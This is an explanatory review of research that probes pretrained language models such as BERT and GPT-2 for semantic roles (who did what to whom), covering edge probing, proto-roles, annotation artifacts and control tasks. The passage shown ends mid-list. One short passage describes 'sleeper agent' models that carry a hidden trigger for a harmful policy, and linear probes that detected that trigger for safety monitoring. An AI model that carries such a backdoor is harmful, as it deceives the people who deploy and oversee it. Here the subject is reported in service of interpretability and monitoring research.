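# Do pretrained language models encode who did what to whom? The evidence from probing

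## Roles, argument order and how a probe reads hidden states

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text. While it processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each word. Since about 2015, researchers have been working out what information such numbers contain. Among other things, they test whether the numbers distinguish "The dog bit the child" from "The child bit the dog". These sentences contain the same words but describe different events, so to tell them apart a model has to represent which participant did the biting and which was bitten.

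An entity's *semantic role*, or thematic role, is the part it plays in an event. In the first sentence, the dog is the *agent*, the one who acts, and the child is the *patient*, the one acted upon. Both are *arguments* of "bit", the entities that the verb connects. Jurafsky and Martin (2015), in *Semantic Role Labeling*, equate understanding an event with being able to answer the question "Who did what to whom". They note that the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a company's purchase of stock may be described with "bought", "sold" or the noun "purchase".

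Semantic roles are easy to confuse with some neighbouring properties. *Grammatical role* is a matter of being the subject or the object. *Order of mention* is the sequence in which a text introduces its entities or facts. *Relation direction* is which of two related items stands on which side of the relation. An active sentence and its passive counterpart show how these come apart:

| | The dog bit the child | The child was bitten by the dog |
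|---|---|---|
| Agent (semantic role) | dog | dog |
| Subject (grammatical role) | dog | child |
| First entity in the text (order of mention) | dog | child |
| Direction of the biting | from dog to child | from dog to child |

The passive changes the subject and the order of mention but not the agent or the direction of the action. A classifier trained and tested only on active sentences could therefore appear to identify agents when it has only learned to identify subjects, or just first nouns.

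This pair doesn't separate subject from first mention, which go together in both columns. A sentence like "It was the child that the dog bit" separates them, because the child comes first but the dog is the subject of "bit". The pair doesn't separate agent from direction either, because biting runs from an agent to a patient. But many relations have a direction and no agent. In "Ann is the parent of Ben", nobody acts on anybody, and swapping the names still makes a true statement false.

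Plausibility is a further complication. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "the ball was kicked by the boy", where common sense alone identifies the agent, with "the chef was pushed by the painter", where only the grammar does. The chef and painter sentence is *reversible*, meaning it stays plausible when agent and patient change places. The dog and child sentences fall in between. Dogs bite children more often than children bite dogs, so a guess from the words alone would be right when the dog bites and wrong when the child does. An *argument swap*, which exchanges two arguments and keeps all the words, exposes such guessing.

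### Why the words alone are not enough

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a learned vector, the token embedding. The smaller version of BERT, a model built at Google, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Llama 3's vectors have 4,096 numbers, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026).

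The simplest way to represent a whole sentence is to add up its word vectors:

$$e_{\text{the}} + e_{\text{dog}} + e_{\text{bit}} + e_{\text{the}} + e_{\text{child}}$$

Addition ignores order, so the total is the same for both sentences, and nothing computed from it can recover who bit whom. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) make a related point with the same pair of sentences in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. The embedding table returns the same vector for "dog" wherever the word appears, so any information a model has about roles must come from the step in which tokens exchange information.

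That step is *attention*. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to that token's vector. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately, which completes the layer. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

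One might expect this mixing to settle the matter by itself. It doesn't, and Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give a short proof. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. Leaving out some scaling, attention computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(XW_q (XW_k)^\top\big)\, X W_v$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights, and $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Now shuffle the rows with a permutation matrix $P$. The matrix of weights, $S$, becomes $PSP^\top$. It multiplies $PXW_v$, and since $P^\top P$ is the identity, the result is the old output with its rows shuffled in the same way. Everything else in the layer treats each row separately. Stacking more layers therefore changes nothing. Without information about position, and with every token free to attend to every other,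 "dog" would have exactly the same hidden state at every layer whether the dog bites or gets bitten. No classifier can return different answers for the same vector.

Designers therefore supply position separately. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. The sum of the word vectors would still be the same for both sentences, because the position vectors for places one to five add up to the same total in each. The sentences differ only once attention operates on the combination of "dog" with place two or with place five. Most newer models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that the match between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes this rotary encoding as the predominant method and names LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek among the model families that use it.

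How a model learns to predict words also matters. BERT's training procedure picks 15 percent of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask marker, and the model learns to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. GPT models learn to predict the next token, and a *causal mask* lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The causal mask itself carries order information. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained next-word models of 1.3 billion parameters with no position encoding. These reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same design with learned position vectors. A BERT-style masked model did far worse without position encoding, with a perplexity of 147.18 against 4.06 with it,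 much as the proof would suggest.

The mask also limits which hidden states can encode a role. Krishnamurthy's equations show that a hidden state in a next-word model depends only on the tokens up to that point. "The dog bit the child" and "The dog was bitten by the child" begin with the same two words, so the hidden state at "dog" is the same in both, though the dog is the agent in the first and the patient in the second. Only the hidden states at later tokens can reflect the difference. For this reason, Denning and colleagues use the vector of the final full stop to represent the sentence in next-word models. In BERT, the hidden state at any token can in principle reflect the whole sentence.

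A network could encode the position of every word perfectly without encoding its role. The second word is the agent in "The dog bit the child" and the patient in "The child was bitten by the dog". Relative order is not enough by itself either, since the noun before the verb is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second. To determine roles from order, the network has to combine the positions of the nouns with the form of the verb, and whether it does so is an empirical question.

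### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to predict a property, such as a word's role, from hidden states. The procedure for roles goes roughly like this:

1. Take a pretrained model and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run sentences through it in which people have labelled the tokens ("dog": agent, "child": patient), and save the hidden state $h$ of each labelled token at one layer.
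3. Train a classifier on these vectors and labels. The standard choice is linear: $\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$. The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per label, $b$ has one number per label, and the output is a probability for each label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that played no part in its training. The share of correct labels is the probe's held-out accuracy.
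5. Repeat with a fresh probe for every layer.

The model's weights must stay frozen while the probe is trained. Otherwise the model might learn roles from the labels, and the result would no longer be about pretraining. Probing was used before transformers existed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015 studies of static word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed fitting a linear classifier at every layer of a network and named these classifiers "probes".

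A linear probe is tiny next to the model it reads. With two labels and BERT's 768-number vectors it has 2 × 768 weights and two offsets, 1,538 numbers in all, while the model has 110 million. And with two labels all it can do is draw one flat boundary through the space of hidden states. It answers "agent" whenever

$$(w_{\text{agent}} - w_{\text{patient}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{agent}} - b_{\text{patient}}) > 0$$

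where $w_{\text{agent}}$ and $w_{\text{patient}}$ are the two rows of $W$. If this works on new sentences, there is a direction in the space along which agents and patients separate.

Haviv and colleagues' study shows why it helps to probe every layer. To test whether their next-word model had learned to represent positions without position encodings, they trained a probe (here a small two-layer network) at each layer to predict a token's place in a text of 1,024 tokens. At the first layer the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could recover positions, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. Much of the information disappeared again towards the end, and a probe on the last layer alone would have missed most of this pattern.

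A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Because a probe can pick up regularities from its own training data, researchers have developed controls to separate what the model encodes from what the probe has learned.

### Decodable, strong, used

If a probe labels 95 percent of held-out tokens correctly, that supports the claim that the role is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can recover it from the hidden states, whether or not the model relies on it. Readers often infer one of two stronger claims from such results, but these are distinct from decodability and from each other.

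A linear probe can decode a role perfectly even when the role barely affects the hidden state as a whole. In a made-up hidden state of 768 numbers, each either +1 or −1, swapping agent and patient might flip exactly one number. A linear probe that reads this number would get every case right. But the cosine similarity between the original and swapped vectors, a common measure of how alike two vectors are (1 means that they point the same way), would be 766/768, or about 0.997. Real models are messier, but Denning and colleagues did find a split of this general kind. In the four models they studied, the overall similarity of sentence vectors reflected syntax rather than who did what to whom, while some attention heads captured roles robustly. They conclude that the models can extract roles, but that roles influence the models' representations more weakly than they influence human judgments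 of similarity.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model *uses* the role, meaning that changing this information would change the output in the predicted way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. A probe will find these as readily as anything else. Testing for use requires a manipulation, ideally an *intervention*, in which researchers edit the internal states and record what happens to the output. Haviv and colleagues used a simpler manipulation. They shuffled the words before a given token, and the model's average prediction error rose from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses position information. The result does show that the predictions depend on order, but because they edited the input, it leaves open whether the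 particular information that the probes had read was responsible.

A small component of a hidden state may steer the output while a large one has no effect. A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that a linear boundary can't separate. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to infer from a failed probe that information is missing, or to treat probe accuracy as proof of causal relevance.

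Anyone who reads a model's internal states to learn what it represents needs to know which of these claims is true. Denning and colleagues argue that one reason to read these states is that asking the model tests something different. A prompt such as "what is the agent of this sentence?" also requires the model to understand the question, and a correct answer may come from shallow heuristics.

People also want to monitor models for safety by reading their hidden states. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger sets off a harmful policy. Linear probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, and decodability was enough for that purpose. But a readout that registers deception, a user and an assistant, without their roles, can't distinguish "The assistant deceived the user" from "The user deceived the assistant".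 If roles are decodable, someone can train a probe for them. If they are only weakly present, a method that compares whole hidden states is likely to miss the difference. And if the model doesn't use them, even an accurate reading won't explain what the model goes on to do.

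## Classifiers trained on text annotated for semantic roles

To train a role probe, researchers need thousands of examples in which people have marked the roles. Much of this material follows PropBank, a scheme that gives each sense of a verb its own list of numbered roles. The numbers mean roughly the same thing across verbs, with ARG0 corresponding to a prototypical agent and ARG1 to a prototypical patient (*Multi-Task Learning for Joint Semantic Role and Proto-Role Labeling*, 2022). In "Mary pushed John", Mary is ARG0 and John is ARG1. The numbered roles are called *core roles*, and *non-core roles* cover meanings such as purpose, cause and negation.

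The best-known probing results on text annotated for semantic roles date from 2019. The scores were high, but their value as evidence that models encode who did what to whom depends on how accurately a probe could predict the roles without any context.

### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced *edge probing*, a single probe design that they applied to eight labelling tasks. For semantic roles, the probe receives a verb and one of its arguments, and has to name the role that the argument fills. With "John was pushed by Mary" and the argument "Mary", it works like this:

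1. The frozen model processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for every token. In the version that worked best, this vector is a weighted sum of the token's hidden states at all layers, and the weights are learned along with the probe.
2. The probe receives only the vectors inside two marked stretches of text, called *spans*. Here these are "pushed" and "Mary".
3. A pooling step turns each span into one vector, using a learned weighted average. This makes little difference for "Mary", but an argument like "strawberry ice cream" has several tokens to combine.
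4. The probe joins the two span vectors end to end and passes them through a small two-layer network, which outputs a separate probability for each role label.

The second step restricts the probe to the vectors from the two spans, which exclude the words "was" and "by". If the probe correctly labels Mary as ARG0, information about the passive must have reached the vector of "pushed" or the vector of "Mary" while the model processed the sentence. But because the annotation supplies the spans, the probe does not have to identify which phrases are the verb's arguments.

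As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the model's word embeddings, which don't depend on context. The embeddings of "pushed" and "Mary" are the same in "Mary was pushed by John" as in "John was pushed by Mary", so the baseline has to give Mary the same role in both. The difference between the probe's scores on the model's contextual representations and on these embeddings measures what context adds. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. A perfect score is 100. GPT here is OpenAI's original 12-layer GPT from 2018.

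| Task | GPT, word embeddings | GPT, all layers | BERT-large, word embeddings | BERT-large, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, all | 67.7 | 89.7 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Core roles | 65.1 | 92.0 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Non-core roles | 73.9 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.2 | 83.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 82.2 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Relations between nouns | 58.2 | 81.0 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

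On core roles, context raises BERT-large's score by 18.3 points, closing about three quarters of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. GPT starts lower and gains even more, although each of its hidden states depends only on the text up to that point. The two spans make up for this because GPT has already processed "John was" when it reaches "pushed", and "by" when it reaches "Mary", so the two vectors together can reflect everything that marks the roles in this sentence.

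The gain is much smaller on non-core roles, and smaller still on *proto-roles* (properties such as whether a participant was aware of the event). Tenney and colleagues concluded that these models encode syntax more than higher-level meaning, and attributed the large gain on core roles to the close tie between those roles and syntax. This tie makes it hard to read 94.6 as a score for understanding events, because a probe that had only located subjects and objects would get a large share of core roles right.

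Relation classification looks like an exception because it is supposed to require semantic reasoning and context adds 26 points for BERT-large, but most of the improvement on this task doesn't require a representation of how the words are arranged. The task uses nine types of relation between two marked nouns, and the label includes the direction. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the correct label is a cause-effect relation that runs from the second noun to the first. Tenney and colleagues suspected that single words like "caused" were enough to label many examples. When they gave the baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence as an extra input, it achieved more than 70 percent of the gain that they had measured with ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks.

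They ran two more checks on ELMo. In the first, they also gave the baseline probe the two words on either side of each token, and it reached 80 to 90 percent of ELMo's performance on core roles. That makes sense for English, where a "by" directly before a noun or a "was" directly before a verb is good evidence of who acted. These small words are how English marks roles, so the role information isn't spurious, but a probe can score well without any analysis of the sentence as a whole. In the second check, they replaced the trained weights above ELMo's word layer with random ones. Averaged over the tasks, training accounted for over 70 percent of the improvement on the baseline. The rest came from an untrained network that only mixes the word vectors, with a trained probe on top.

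### Roles across the layers

The edge-probing scores come from all the layers together. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked where in BERT the information for each task appears, using two measures. The first comes from the weights that the probe learns for the layers. If $s_\ell$ is the weight on layer $\ell$, and the weights sum to one, the "centre of gravity" is the average layer:

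$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

For the second, they trained a series of probes. The first had access only to the word embeddings, the next to the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the full network. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the improvement in F1 when layer $\ell$ is added. The "expected layer" is then

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

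This is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it gets right from the embeddings or never gets right.

Both measures gave the same order of tasks: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and, last, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers had traditionally arranged language-processing systems in much the same order, which explains the paper's title. The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. For proto-roles and relations, however, the learned weights were close to uniform and the probes kept improving across nearly all layers, so this information did not appear at any particular place in the network.

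The two measures give different absolute positions. In the 24-layer model, the largest improvements for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to "heuristic shortcuts": shallow statistics are enough for many examples, and only the harder ones need the later layers. If that is right, the expected layer for semantic roles depends partly on the test data. A corpus with more unusual word orders and more reversible sentences would presumably raise it.

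The average order also doesn't hold for every sentence. Tenney and colleagues give the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "defeated". According to their poster for the study, the role probe for the 12-layer BERT settled on ARG1 for "toronto" by layer 2 or 3. The entity-type probe first labelled "toronto" as a place, then switched to an organisation, the sports team, between layers 3 and 7. They interpret this as the network using the role to correct the entity type. The results fit that interpretation, but they come from separate probes and show only which label became decodable first, not whether the network used the role to correct the entity type.

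A different probe gave a similar curve. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used a linear classifier on one layer at a time, with less capacity to work things out for itself. One of their seventeen tasks was to label semantic dependencies, which are links between pairs of words whose meanings combine. The classifier received the vectors of two linked words, $w_1$ and $w_2$, together with their elementwise product, and had to name the type of link. Its scores at three points in each network were:

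| Model | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.35 | 93.18 (layer 8) | 90.10 (layer 12) |
| BERT-large | 81.25 | 93.86 (layer 15) | 85.98 (layer 24) |
| GPT | 80.50 | 91.18 (layer 7) | 87.47 (layer 12) |

Scores for all three models rise and then fall across the layers, as position information did in Haviv and colleagues' study. GloVe vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector regardless of context, scored 71.84, so a linear classifier can label most links correctly even without context. In BERT-base, the classifier makes roughly two thirds fewer errors on the middle layers than on layer 0.

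In a companion task, the classifier had to decide whether two words were linked at all. Half of the test pairs were real links. Liu and colleagues made the other half by keeping one word of a real link and replacing the other with a random word from the same sentence. BERT-base improved only from 80.26 at layer 0 to 86.74 at layer 9. This second task matters at least as much as the first for the question of who did what to whom, because a label like "agent" is of little use unless we know which event the agent belongs to. Edge probing doesn't test this, because the verb and the argument are marked in advance.

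Liu and colleagues also tested the roles that prepositions express. "In" can introduce a place or a time, so the preposition alone often doesn't determine the role. BERT-base's score rose from 42.11 at layer 0 to 79.61 at layer 8, a much steeper rise than on semantic dependencies. The best earlier system without pretraining had scored 66.89. These roles mostly cover times, places, goals and the like, and don't distinguish agents from patients. But the results do show how much context contributes when the words themselves are ambiguous.

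### Proto-roles

Role labels like ARG0 presuppose that every argument has one definite role. But linguists have never agreed on a list of roles, and some arguments seem to have two. In "John ran into the house", John starts the movement and also moves. In 1991 the linguist David Dowty proposed replacing the list with two clusters of properties, and an argument can have more or fewer properties from each. The *proto-agent* cluster includes acting voluntarily, being sentient, causing an event or a change in another participant, and moving. The *proto-patient* cluster includes changing state, being causally affected and staying still relative to another participant. When a verb has a subject and an object, the argument with the most proto-agent properties becomes the subject. The subject of "build" has all the proto-agent properties, while the subject of "fear" neither acts voluntarily nor causes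 an event.

Annotators can measure semantic roles by rating how likely it is that a participant was aware of the event or chose to take part in it. In one such dataset, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the subject of "kill" scores 0.925 for awareness and the object scores 0.575. For "amaze", the subject scores only 0.25 and the object scores 1, because whoever is amazed must notice something, but the cause of the amazement need not.

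Proietti, Lebani and Lenci (2022), in *Does BERT Recognize an Agent?*, used these ratings to probe BERT-large. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state of the verb, not of its arguments, to the ratings for 14 properties. On held-out verbs, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

In their first experiment, they averaged each verb's vectors over all its occurrences. The profiles predicted from BERT's vectors correlated with the human ones at 0.74, compared with 0.71 for an older model with one fixed vector per word and 0.64 for random vectors. Random vectors did this well because verbs have similar profiles. Subjects tend to be aware and sentient, so a map that outputs the typical profile for every verb will correlate well with most of the human profiles.

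A second experiment used individual occurrences of verbs and transformed the ratings to remove what the profiles had in common. The random baseline then dropped to about zero, and BERT's correlation was 0.50 for properties of the subject and 0.40 for properties of the object. These correlations are clear evidence that the verb's hidden state contains some proto-role information, though the predictions made from it were far from precise.

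This result is weaker evidence about who did what to whom. "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" have the same verb, and in both the subject bites and the object is bitten. A map could therefore predict the properties of biters and bitten from the verb alone, without any information about who bit whom. Proietti and colleagues partly addressed this with verbs whose subject can either cause a change or undergo it. In "Tony broke the window" the subject causes the breaking, and in "The window broke" the subject breaks. A map that relied only on the verb's usual profile would treat the two subjects alike, but in 35 of 50 such pairs, their map gave more proto-agent properties to the subject of the transitive sentence, as the theory predicts.

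But the subjects also differ in animacy, since Tony is a person and the window is a thing. In six of the 15 failed pairs, the intransitive sentence had a more animate subject than the transitive one. Proietti and colleagues suspect that this influenced the predictions, citing Klafka and Ettinger, who could recover a subject's animacy from the vector of its verb. Ruling out animacy would require pairs whose subjects are equally animate.

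A follow-up study, *On the Proto-Role Properties Inferred by Transformer Language Models* (Proietti, Lebani and Lenci, 2024), compared four models. The table gives the average correlation per verb.

| Model | Parameters | Subject properties | Object properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 336 million | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| DistilBERT | about 60 million | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.26 |
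| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 0.41 | 0.21 |

The two next-word models do worst on objects. Objects usually follow the verb in English, so the causal mask keeps the particular object out of the verb's hidden state. A probe that read these models at a later token might well find more, so the table mainly shows what GPT-2 encodes at the verb rather than what it encodes overall.

Model size made little difference to the correlations. GPT2-XL has more than twenty times as many parameters as Pythia-70m, but its correlations were only 0.01 higher for subjects and 0.05 higher for objects. Proietti and colleagues caution that this may not hold for much larger models such as GPT-3 or Llama, which they did not test.

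### How the annotation scheme changes the result

In the edge-probing results, BERT-large appears to encode roles well or poorly depending on the annotation. Context closes about 77 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect score for core roles, but only 30 percent for the first proto-role dataset and 14 percent for the second, even though both kinds of annotation describe a verb and one of its arguments.

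Some of the difference probably lies in the model, since syntax is a good guide to ARG0 and ARG1 but a poor guide to whether someone was aware of being pushed. Other causes lie in the data. Many proto-role properties follow from the noun, since a person is sentient in any sentence, so context has less to add. The proto-role training sets are also much smaller. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) reports about 7,600 and 4,900 examples for the two sets, compared with about 599,000 for PropBank-style roles. A small neural network may have had too few examples to find the information.

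Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed BERT's layers for semantic roles under several annotation schemes in *A Matter of Framing* (2020). The results differed between schemes, and even between two implementations of the same scheme. A claim such as "BERT represents roles in its middle layers" is therefore incomplete without the definition of roles used.

Other researchers changed the method as well as the annotation. Conia and Navigli, in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), found that the hidden state of a predicate encodes the structure of its arguments, which agrees with the proto-role results on verbs. Hou and Sachan, in *Bird's Eye* (2021), replaced the classifier with an estimate of how much information hidden states share with a graph of the sentence. They compared grammatical graphs with graphs in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which link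 events to their participants, and found that BERT encodes some information of both kinds, but more of the grammatical kind. Gangal and Hovy, in *BERTering RAMS* (2020), studied attention instead of hidden states, using RAMS, a collection of news texts annotated with events and their participants. Without any training on the task, single attention heads in BERT picked out an event's arguments only modestly better than chance.

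### How much of a role probe's score comes from the words

In ordinary text, the words themselves indicate who did what. If "spilled" appears with "waiter" and "soup", the waiter did the spilling. This is how the word-embedding baseline for BERT-large reaches 76.5 on semantic roles without any information about the rest of the sentence. A probe may do so well partly because it has memorised examples. If the training data contain the verb "spilled" with the argument "the waiter", always labelled as an agent, the probe can label the same pair correctly in the test data without help from the model.

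Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured how often classifiers could rely on memorisation in 17 edge-probing datasets. They counted the test items that also occur in the training data and always have the same label there. These items made up 32.07 percent of the test set for semantic roles, 5.2 and 7.2 percent for the two proto-role datasets, and 3.35 percent for relation classification. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of the performance on the proto-role and relation classification datasets.

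They then removed the memorisable items and compared BERT with a copy whose weights were random. The random copy is a useful comparison because its vectors still differ from word to word. A probe can therefore learn which words tend to have which roles, but it can't benefit from anything that the network learned in pretraining. Accuracy on the remaining items was as follows, using the top layer of the 12-layer BERT:

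| Task | Probe | Pretrained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | linear | 67.79 | 44.45 |
| Semantic roles | small neural network | 80.26 | 51.06 |
| Relations between nouns | linear | 55.10 | 22.39 |
| Relations between nouns | small neural network | 65.04 | 26.01 |

Removing the easy items lowered the neural probe's accuracy by about 5 percent of its original value on the pretrained model and by about 15 percent on the random one. The probe had relied more on memorisation with the random model, so the difference between the two models grew from about 25 points to 29. The figures for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, were almost the same. The easy items therefore inflated the published scores, but they don't account for BERT's advantage and, if anything, had hidden part of it.

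Results for proto-roles were less consistent. With the neural probe, pretrained BERT beat the random copy by 18 F1 points on the first dataset (81.97 against 63.68) but by only 6 on the second (77.91 against 72.06). Again, the results differ too much between datasets for either gap to represent proto-roles in general.

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the probe's by comparing the model with a random network or by using control tasks, which test how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's study makes it hard to argue that BERT's role scores come from the probe alone.

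Even when repeated items are filtered out, a probe that has never encountered "spilled" with "the waiter" may have learned that people tend to be agents and liquids tend not to be. Pretraining could help it generalize in this way, because BERT's vectors group similar words together and random vectors don't. Some of BERT's 29-point lead could therefore reflect better guessing about unfamiliar words rather than better tracking of who acted. Tenney and colleagues' baseline already includes BERT's own pretrained word embeddings, so their 18-point gain on core roles is harder to explain in this way. The vectors must contain some information about the surrounding sentence, but it could be simpler than a role, such as whether the noun is a subject or follows "by".

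The scores also come from older models. The largest model in any of these probing experiments is GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the evidence is about two sizes of BERT from 2018. More recent studies of roles, such as those by Denning and colleagues and by Griffiths and Musolesi, rely less on scores from annotated corpora.

A larger model wouldn't solve the problem with the test sentences, however, because in most sentences of ordinary text the likely agent is the actual agent. A probe could fail on nearly every sentence like "The child bit the dog" and its average score would drop by only a few points. To check for this, researchers have to score such sentences separately or construct them, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did by swapping subjects and objects.

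## Separating what the model encodes from what the probe learns

Careful choice of sentences doesn't remove every doubt about a probe's score, because a probe can work out a role that the model never computed. Suppose a noun's hidden state carried only two bits: $f$, which is 1 if the noun comes first, and $p$, which is 1 if the sentence is passive. The dog and the child then give four cases:

| Sentence | Noun | $f$ | $p$ | Role |
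|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the child | dog | 1 | 0 | agent |
| The dog bit the child | child | 0 | 0 | patient |
| The child was bitten by the dog | child | 1 | 1 | patient |
| The child was bitten by the dog | dog | 0 | 1 | agent |

The noun is the agent when exactly one of the bits is 1, a function called *exclusive-or* (XOR). Neither bit alone predicts whether the noun is the agent, since half of the first nouns are agents and so are half of the nouns in the passive sentence.

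A linear probe can't compute this. It predicts "agent" when $w_f f + w_p p + b > 0$, so classifying both agents correctly requires $w_f + b > 0$ and $w_p + b > 0$, which add up to $w_f + w_p + 2b > 0$. Classifying both patients correctly requires $b \le 0$ and $w_f + w_p + b \le 0$, which add up to $w_f + w_p + 2b \le 0$. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

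A probe with one hidden layer needs only two hidden units. With $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the sum

$$\text{ReLU}(f - p) + \text{ReLU}(p - f)$$

is 1 for both agents and 0 for both patients. This probe labels every noun correctly, although the model only recorded word order and voice. The step that turns these into a role takes place in the probe.

The linear probe's ceiling of 75 percent also depends on having equal numbers of active and passive sentences. If nine sentences in ten were active, a probe that used only $f$ would score 90 percent.

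### Control tasks

One way to find out what a probe can do by itself is to give it labels that the model can't have encoded. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. For roles, this would mean tossing a coin for each noun, so that "dog" might count as an agent in every sentence. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

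$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on the first layer of ELMo by having them identify a word's part of speech and find the word it depends on grammatically.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
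| Parts of speech | one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large hidden layer raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and memorisation by more than 20 points. The result is less clear for dependencies, where the hidden layer beats the bilinear probe (which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a weight matrix) by 3.3 points, so some of this information may be in a form that the simpler probe can't extract. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, hardly changed the selectivity of the networks with hidden layers.

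The probes also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the final "s" and the proper noun separately and then combined them, as in the exclusive-or example.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the word itself was easier to identify from the first layer. This matters for newer models too, since *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how easily a token's identity can be read from its hidden state doesn't change steadily with depth.

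The exclusive-or example is a counterexample to Barez and colleagues' view that high selectivity suggests the representation genuinely encodes the property. Its hidden states contain no word identities, so a probe would do no better than chance on new sentences in the control task, which gives words random labels. The network with a hidden layer would look highly selective because it would score 100 percent on roles and about 50 percent on the control.

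A control has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Success rates differ between earlier and later states, so one control gives all states at the same position in the reasoning the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. For roles, one could assign a random label to each combination of sentence position and voice. The hidden-layer probe could learn any such labelling of the four cases, so its selectivity would fall to zero.

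A high control score can also come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests pointed the opposite way. The study attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation can't contribute to the control score. It can, because a control label depends on the word's identity, which pretrained hidden states encode.

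### Description length and untrained models

Accuracy ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. In the *online code*, they proceed in blocks:

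1. Alice sends the first $n_1$ labels without compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
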